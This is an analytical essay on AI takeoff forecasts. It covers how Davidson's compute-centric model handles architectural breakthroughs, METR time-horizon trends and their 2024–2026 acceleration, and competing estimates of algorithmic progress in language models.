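The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that progress is smooth in two places. Research raises efficiency along one curve, and effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do along a second curve, which Davidson interpolated between the points where AI can do 20% and 100% of tasks. The report rules out discrete jumps in which AI suddenly automates many tasks at once.

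Davidson also keeps to the current paradigm. Cotra gave a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low, and Davidson cut this to 4%.

Past breakthroughs affect the model through r. The report discusses, for example, the shift in computer vision around 2012. Before then, compute was a small part of a project's cost, so researchers had little reason to economise on it. Training costs then rose quickly, which strengthened the incentive, so some of the efficiency gains that Hernandez and Brown measured may have been a one-time effect. Davidson replies that one-time gains often drive progress, and that a smooth curve is many such gains added together. On this view, diminishing returns mean that the gains become smaller and rarer.

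This is a reasonable theory if progress comes from many gains, none of them very large. But if a few breakthroughs account for most of the progress, r captures only their average effect, as Cotra's halving times did.

A footnote in the same report describes how a large gain could stay hidden. Suppose that training an older algorithm on D data points takes 10 × D<sup>1.2</sup> FLOP, and training a newer one takes 1,000 × D<sup>0.8</sup>. They need the same compute when D<sup>0.4</sup> = 100, which is at 100,000 data points. At ten billion data points, the newer algorithm needs only a hundredth as much compute as the older one. Researchers working at small scale would have no use for the newer algorithm, so it would become worthwhile only as compute budgets grew.

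Davidson says that if every tenfold increase in physical compute made new easy improvements available, software would improve much faster around the time human-level AI arrives than his model predicts. His equation can't represent this because R only accumulates, with diminishing returns.

Davidson's model includes one kind of discovery, which is that developers can often improve a system's answers by letting it think for longer, for example by generating many solutions and keeping the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing the best of 100 solutions improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the AI system 30 times larger. He guesses that trading longer thinking for less training could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, or possibly more. Including this trade brings his best-guess date forward by about five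 years. But the model assumes that the trade is already available on known terms and doesn't need to be discovered.

The model has one abrupt event, "wakeup time", when investors grasp what AI is worth and spending starts to grow faster. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls it a discontinuity. In the best-guess run, it happens when AI could automate 6% of tasks. A breakthrough could plausibly trigger it earlier, but in the model it depends only on the level of automation.

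### What the adjustment by hand did

For the simulated runs, Davidson discarded draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The median takeoff took 2.9 years. The fastest runs, none of which contained a breakthrough, combined a small gap with plenty of room to increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips, and often with AI research that was already heavily automated.

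He then made two corrections by eye. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because a sudden jump might carry AI across even a large gap. He also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%, because it takes time to deploy AI in research, move people to new work and gather data.

A reader can partly separate the two by applying only the 30%, as in the third column of the table. All figures are in years.

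| Percentile | Simulated takeoff | Simulated takeoff, 30% longer | Davidson's final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 16 | 20 |

The median takeoff changes little, from 2.9 to 3 years, because two effects of breakthroughs mostly cancel out. The delays lengthen it by almost a year, and the jumps shorten it by most of that amount. At the 80th percentile, the delays explain the whole change. At the 90th, they explain about half of it, and the jumps can't explain the rest because they only shorten takeoffs.

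Jumps in AI progress matter most for the probability of a very fast takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff of under a year if progress is continuous and about 25% overall. Lengthening the simulated takeoff times by 30% to account for delays would alone lower the 15% to about 10%. The jumps therefore add roughly 15 percentage points, and the delays offset 5 of them.

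The same post gives about a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than three months, the scenario that leaves the least time to react. In the simulation, the first percentile is 0.3 years, or nearly four months, so the simulated chance is below 1%. Nearly all of the 10% therefore comes from the adjustment. Davidson marks the 10% estimate as especially fragile.

The source of the 15 points is less clear. Davidson tentatively puts 6% on a substantial discontinuity around the human range, which he defines, following the research group AI Impacts, as more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening on one occasion. If every discontinuity leads to a takeoff of less than a year, and a tenth of smooth takeoffs are also that short, the total chance of such a takeoff is only 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10, or about 15%. Reaching 25% would require about a 17% chance of a discontinuity.

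The definition requires a jump worth ten years of progress, which is 5 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year. That is more than the whole gap in the best-guess scenario, so a smaller jump could close it. A jump of 2.5 OOMs would not meet the definition but would still cover three quarters of the median simulated gap. The ten-year threshold is therefore too high for anyone concerned with lead time, and the 6% understates the chance of a jump that would matter to them.

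The 6% also can't be converted into a single annual rate, because it applies to the whole crossing, however long that takes. Spread over three years, it comes to about 2% a year, and over twelve and a half years, about 0.5%. But a slow takeoff shouldn't by itself make breakthroughs rarer in a given year. At a constant 2% a year, a takeoff that would otherwise last twelve and a half years has a 22% chance of including a breakthrough. A slow takeoff is therefore more likely than a fast one to be interrupted by a breakthrough, and using the same probability for all takeoffs misses this difference.

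Davidson gives little argument for the 6% and doesn't claim much precision for it. He finds the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing, but in setting out the best case for a fast takeoff he notes that discontinuities in technology aren't that rare. Lowering the median requirement, an ordinary input, from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP raises his probability of a takeoff under a year from 25% to 40%, a bigger change than the net effect of adding jumps and delays.

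The explicit allowance for jumps also covers only faster progress, not delays. The *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* argues that deep learning has structural weaknesses, such as its reliance on correlation and its trouble with rare cases, which extra compute for 2020-era models won't fix. The search for breakthroughs that do fix them might then delay the whole timeline. Davidson lists the need for new paradigms among the reasons to expect a slow takeoff, but his 30% covers deployment, staffing and data, with no explicit allowance for waiting on a discovery.

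### What later models kept

The later models still have no event that stands for a breakthrough. *GATE* ties software progress smoothly to research spending, as Davidson does.

The AI Futures Model uses milestones for particular kinds of AI worker instead of Davidson's percentage of automated tasks. Kokotajlo left open whether to add new paradigms to the model. If he is right that new paradigms will arrive soon after AI dramatically speeds up research, then takeoff causes some breakthroughs, and forecasters can't determine how often breakthroughs will happen from the history of human research alone.

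### When AI does the research

Davidson's research equation shows what happens even without breakthroughs. Suppose that AI does all the software research, the stock of chips stays fixed and λ is 1. Research input is then proportional to S, which is itself proportional to R<sup>r</sup>, so

growth rate of R ∝ R<sup>r − 1</sup>

As research accumulates, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the accelerating case a software singularity, though in practice the acceleration would end as software neared its physical limits.

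Each doubling of software takes 2<sup>(1 − r)/r</sup> times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long at r = 1.25 and 1.19 times as long at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (about three orders of magnitude) take about six months at r = 1.25 and about two years at r = 0.8.

Davidson uses rough arithmetic to estimate that AI researchers could double software efficiency in a month. If 20,000 good researchers double it in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that the work will be 100 times harder by the time AI matches people at every cognitive task, so a doubling would then take 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the compute used for a four-month training run of 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP could run about 100 million AI researchers. They would need about two weeks for a doubling, which he rounds up to a month.

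Whether r would still be above 1 at that point depends a good deal on how one treats past breakthroughs. Davidson starts from 2.9, a figure for the efficiency of running image classifiers, and lowers it to 2.2 because research on that problem probably grew faster than computer vision as a whole. He then takes off a quarter for the one-time effects of 2012, which leaves about 1.7, and a third of that because returns should worsen as software nears its limits. The result is 1.1. It would have been about 1.5 if he had treated 2012 as fully repeatable, and about 0.7 if he had taken off half instead of a quarter. At 0.7, software progress would slow down unless the supply of chips grew.

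A breakthrough has a larger effect if it arrives once AI does all the research than if it arrives today. A design that triples efficiency would then also triple the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, whereas it doesn't change the number of human researchers. Under the equation, every later doubling then takes a third as long, so a doubling that would have taken a month takes ten days.

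Breakthroughs might also become more frequent. If the chance of finding a new architecture in a given year rises with the amount of research done that year, more researchers mean a higher hazard rate, and Davidson expects the first human-level systems to increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* also suggests, more speculatively, that AI that is better at research than any person might notice kinds of improvement that people can't see. Many of these might remain to be found, since nobody could have found them before.

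Davidson puts the chance of a software singularity at about 50% if AI only reduces the compute needed to run existing capabilities, and at about 85% if it also develops new ones. After considering bottlenecks, he settles on 65%.

The main bottleneck is experiments. An idea for a new architecture is of little use until somebody has trained a network with it, and that takes chips, which extra researchers don't supply. Davidson's model treats the compute used for experiments like machinery in the rest of the economy, so a shortage of it limits what extra researchers can achieve. The strength of this limit is very uncertain. For hardware research, where the limit comes from physical equipment, Davidson offers what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI workers with no new equipment would speed up progress about a hundredfold.

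The limit may be tighter for breakthroughs than for small improvements. In a test on 10,000 data points, the algorithm from Davidson's footnote that wins at scale uses about 2.5 times as much compute as the other, so a researcher who could run only small experiments would reject it. To find it, the researcher needs either a theory that predicts how compute use grows with scale or enough compute to test past the point where it becomes the more efficient of the two. Experiments also take time. If the decisive test is a four-month training run, even a hundred million researchers can't have the answer in two weeks.

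Automated researchers could partly overcome a shortage of chips by designing experiments that use less compute and by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. How much this helps depends on how new architectures behave at small scale. The transformer already beat the LSTM in the small networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and automated researchers could test thousands of designs like that. But if the next important design beats existing ones only at the scale of a frontier training run, testing each candidate will occupy a large share of a developer's chips for months, and most of the extra researchers will be waiting for results.

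## Does extrapolating a capability trend already allow for breakthroughs?

Compute-based models start from inputs such as chips, spending and research effort. A forecaster can instead measure what AI systems can do each year and extrapolate the trend. Better chips, bigger budgets and new ideas all contributed to past gains, so the trend's slope includes their combined effect. Someone who forecasts this way can argue that the trend already includes breakthroughs, and that adding a separate term for them would count them twice.

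### From task lengths to a date

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The team timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI systems the same tasks.

For each system, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It uses human time to measure difficulty, and AI agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person. Success rates can vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results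 on the rest.

METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against the system's release date. The points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019 (207 days). A forecaster can read a date off that line:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon reaches a month 4.2 years later, in spring 2029.

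Fitting a different curve would change the forecast dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, explains that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. Without one, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different ceilings.

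### When past breakthroughs are a safe guide

Extrapolating a capability trend accounts for breakthroughs on average, provided that discoveries stay as large and as frequent as before. How far future progress could depart from that average depends on how many discoveries produced the past trend.

Suppose progress over some period is the sum of similar, independent advances that arrive at random at a constant rate, with N expected in the period. The actual number has a standard deviation of √N, so the relative spread of progress is 1/√N. For 100 expected advances, the spread is 10%, and a forecaster can more or less ignore this randomness. For two, it is 71%, with a 14% chance of no advances and a 14% chance of four or more, which would be at least twice the expected progress.

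Chance also affected the slope that the forecaster measured. If the past and future periods are equally long, the spread of the difference between them is √2 times the spread for either period alone, or 14% for 100 advances per period and 100% for two.

Differences in the size of advances widen the spread. If their sizes, in orders of magnitude, have a standard deviation twice their mean, 100 advances give as much spread as 20 equal ones. Growth in physical compute is steadier, so including it narrows the relative spread. Algorithms supplied a little under half of the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025, according to Epoch's figures, so the 71% would shrink to about 33% of total growth.

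The argument also has a problem specific to architecture, because METR's series starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Unlike the trends in efficiency studies whose data begin in 2012, METR's trend therefore includes no replacement of the standard architecture. A forecaster who expects another change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers can't claim that METR's trend already includes a change of that size.

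### The trend since 2024

A forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling trend would soon have been wrong. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and compared doubling times measured from three starting dates.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
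| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At 89 days per doubling, going from one hour to a working month takes 1.8 years instead of 4.2. If the count starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the date for reaching a working month moves from spring 2029 to December 2026.

The 89-day doubling time is uncertain. METR gave no confidence interval for it, and part of the acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling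 time of four months. At that rate, the same step takes about 2.5 years.

Measuring AI capability by how long tasks take humans may distort the slope of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent speed in those years came from measuring progress in human time.

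This can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 320 minutes, both above the easy stretch. That rise implies a doubling time of about 113 days, which is a crude estimate from two models with wide error bars but still much shorter than seven months.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration with a different measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, and the top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch did not compare this fit with a smooth exponential.

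### What reasoning models explain

Most accounts attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break Epoch found in the trend.

The fitting method probably explains those five months. Epoch's two lines had to meet, so the fit could not show a sudden rise, and the steeper line had to start early to compensate. In a later analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted reasoning and non-reasoning models separately and got slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, not far from the April break.

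Reasoning models brought a jump and a steeper slope. The jump was worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope adds nearly 8 points a year, so after two years it had contributed more than three times as much as the jump. A forecasting model that included the discovery only as a one-off gain would have missed most of its effect. Kokotajlo's suggestion of a yearly chance that the slope changes fits this case better. The size of the jump is less certain, because Epoch's 90% ranges for individual models on the two lines overlap at that date.

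Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation more directly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. On three measures (the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, which makes a large difference to forecasts several years ahead.

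The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers.

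Epoch also cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months: more reinforcement learning, written reasoning steps and more compute spent on each answer. These are changes to training and inference (running a trained model), and none of them needs a new architecture. Epoch identifies GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor and thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, for a gain it puts very roughly at a factor of ten. The clearest bend in the capability trend therefore did not come from an architectural breakthrough. It shows that one discovery can change such a trend, but it is weak evidence of what a new architecture would do.

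The bend does help estimate N. The recent growth rate is 2.3 times the 2019 to 2025 average, based on doubling times of 89 and 207 days. If 100 small advances had produced six years of growth, two years would contain about 33, with a spread of 17%. A rate 2.3 times the average would then be more than seven standard deviations above it, which rules out luck. With only two advances in six years, the same rate would be about one standard deviation above average, which is unsurprising. The bend could also mean that many small advances began to arrive faster, perhaps because developers put more effort into research. In both cases, a forecaster who relied on the old slope would have been badly wrong, even though that slope reflected every discovery made up to then.

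### If compute growth slows

Extrapolating the slope can also overstate future progress. Developers made their past discoveries while their supply of chips was growing very quickly, and many of those discoveries needed large experiments. If the supply grows more slowly, discoveries may slow too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a model in November 2025. It has two equations:

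growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation is what a research equation like Davidson's gives in the long run if experiments are the only input. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

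The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms stay the same within each family. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top of that range.

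They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which show growth slowing from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend, because more of the growth needed to reach it happens in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays are even longer. Including human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

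This is a useful correction to simple extrapolation, but it does not represent breakthroughs as events. In the second equation, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, which rules out a discovery that takes little compute and has a large effect. A forecaster could add one to the first equation by hand. With γ at 0.45, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, or 1.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that brings every later date forward by about ten months. This is close to the nine months' worth of progress in the reasoning jump on Epoch's index, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The adjustment would still leave out the steeper slope that followed the jump.

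The model also assumes that horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's January table casts doubt on the constant growth in horizon. If horizons began to grow twice as fast while research compute did not, then either the two are not proportional or the constant linking them changed when reasoning models arrived. The compute series excludes inference, which received some of the new spending.

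Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Labour never holds research back in their model, so using AI systems as researchers can't speed it up, and the feedback at the centre of Davidson's takeoff model can't occur.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this feedback has begun. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes most of the first acceleration, so this is a second one. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that share very uncertain.

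Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The attribution also doesn't show what the AI-assisted researchers found, which could include better architectures. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A steeper slope is the better reading only when the unreleased models are included. An outside forecaster may therefore be unable to tell a jump from a change of slope until months after the developer can.

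### The limits of the yardstick

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most of the tasks in the set, so the estimate of that length depends largely on a few long tasks whose own lengths are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from under three hours to about twelve.

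METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, the tasks can't reliably measure gains from either breakthroughs or ordinary progress. If a discovery had raised the horizon from 20 hours to 200, they could not have reliably distinguished the two horizons.

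*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of results, published on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

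Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a forecast built on time horizons, such as the AI Futures Model's, needs a slower trend or a much higher threshold.

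The weak results on judgement matter especially for breakthroughs, because finding a new architecture depends on choosing a good research direction, and that choice is hard to score automatically. Time horizons on tasks that can be scored automatically could therefore keep doubling while AI systems remain poor at finding the next architecture.

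## How often have large architectural gains come, and how large were they?

A forecaster who models architectural breakthroughs as events needs to know how large past ones were and how often they came. Researchers have estimated their sizes from experiments on small networks and from statistics on published results, and the estimates differ by large factors. The frequency is even less certain, because the standard architecture for language modelling has changed only once since 2012.

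### Improvements to a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They published their results in November 2025 and later revised them. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the revision.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher swaps one component of a network for an older one and measures how much more compute the network then needs to reach the same loss. The test network was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards.

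| Newer component | Replaces | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU activation | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
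| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 times |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two. Papers that introduced such improvements also tended to report larger gains than later comparisons found, so a forecaster who relies on the figures in those papers will overestimate the gains.

Multiplying the gains together makes the error worse. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, to approximate an early transformer, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while the product of the separate estimates was 3.55. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the measured gain at this scale was 7.9 times, while the product was 21.7. They compare putting an old component into a modern network to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A simulation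 that multiplies efficiency by each new discovery, as *Pseudocode for the model* does, would therefore overstate progress if it took the size of each gain from ablations.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the study added estimates from other research: about 3 times for better training data, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each piece of text. These brought the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

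### The transformer's advantage at larger scales

Most of the missing factor appears when compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, then fitted a power law to each design's loss minus a floor of 1.9.

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

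A larger exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows. Switching from the LSTM to the early transformer raised the exponent by about a third, while the later refinements hardly changed it. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in an early transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage over an LSTM.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the assumed budget of a leading model in 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer multiplies compute efficiency by 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers train smaller models on more data for the same compute, adds a factor of 3.7 that also grows with scale. All other improvements together add a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), 88% of the total depends on scale, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

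These totals are much less secure than the small-scale measurements. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on several of the competing estimates, points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The extrapolation covers five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the curve matched to their data at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of their paper gave a total of 6,930 times.

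The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have published little on how to scale them, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Plain gradient descent similarly looked hopeless for transformers until researchers found settings that made it competitive. On the other hand, all the networks read only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers may benefit more than LSTMs from longer texts. Other studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite have mixed results. One found a steeper exponent for transformers in speech modelling, while another found little difference in translation between pure transformers and LSTM hybrids.

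What survives these doubts is the ranking. In every variation they tried, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the measured progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated the gain from the same architectural change at only 7.2 times, about 20% of a decade's algorithmic progress in OOMs. That study compared 103 published transformers with 127 other networks. It assumed that a transformer reduces the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale (an estimated 4.6%) and that methods improve at a constant exponential rate. Compute budgets grew over the same period, so if the transformer's advantage grew with them, the fitted yearly trend would include much of that growth. The estimates of 7.2 and 352 therefore conflict less than they seem to.

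### Why one multiplier misleads

Small differences between exponents have large effects. Suppose that the distance to the loss floor falls as C<sup>−0.05</sup> under an old design and as C<sup>−0.06</sup> under a new one, with compute C measured relative to the point where the two curves cross. The old design needs C<sup>1.2</sup> to match the new one at C, so the compute gain is C<sup>0.2</sup>. The gain is 10 at 10<sup>5</sup> times the compute of the crossing point, and 100 at 10<sup>10</sup> times. If C is instead the old design's compute, the same gain is C<sup>1/6</sup>. Below the crossing point the gain is less than 1, so the new design is worse.

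The example also shows why the measurements above are so sensitive to small changes in the exponent. The gain at 10<sup>10</sup> would be 10 instead of 100 if the new exponent were 0.055, and 1,000 if it were 0.065. A researcher who can test only small networks would struggle to tell these cases apart.

The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the choice of performance target, as it did with AlexNet. An easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an early model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target. Algorithms then seem to account for almost all of the progress.

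Forethought uses figures from the earlier version of the paper to show how compute growth affects the yearly rate of progress. With compute growing as it did historically, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7 months. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, it halved about every 13 months, and nearly all the remaining progress still came from the transformer.

### Conflicting overall rates

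Newer estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress are mostly higher than the threefold yearly gain that many forecasts use. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With this scale, they could compare models that never took the same test and estimate how much compute it took to reach a given capability in different years. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main method gives a sixfold yearly gain, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold gains.

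The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level. The compute required falls by a factor of 16 per year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

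In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation to leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | none for the yearly rate |
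| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |

The ranges are not comparable. Patel and Han's is a one-standard-deviation range that leaves out much of the uncertainty about their settings, while the range of 1.5 to 64 is a 95% interval recalculated with newer data.

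Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its output, which saves much compute but doesn't help anyone build the strong model. Only the frontier rate affects when a new capability first arrives, so a timeline model shouldn't use the catch-up figure of 60.

The fits are also noisy. The 30,000-fold rate comes from one capability level, where the models appeared within seven months of each other. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. A rerun without them lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable. MIRI itself expected 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

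In statistical estimates generally, the effect of better methods is hard to separate from the effect of larger budgets, because the laboratories with the largest budgets often have the best methods too. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could have made the growth rate in Ho's own 2024 study as much as nine times too high. Close agreement between estimates doesn't necessarily confirm them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things.

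Ho's best guess is that compute efficiency, with post-training included, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He says this is hard to believe because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, used compute about a million times as efficiently, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

Better data could explain much of the difference. Patel and Han found that data improvements from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while improvements to the model and its training had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Architecture alone contributed less than 3.7 times, since that figure includes optimisers and training schedules. But a test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP misses gains that appear only in larger networks, and Patel and Han stress that many design changes were valuable because they kept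 very large training runs from failing.

The higher rates already include the transformer's growing advantage and the better data, so a breakthrough term added to one of them should cover only gains beyond those.

### One event in fourteen years

If a breakthrough means replacing the standard architecture, language modelling had one from 2012 to 2026, a rate of about 0.07 a year.

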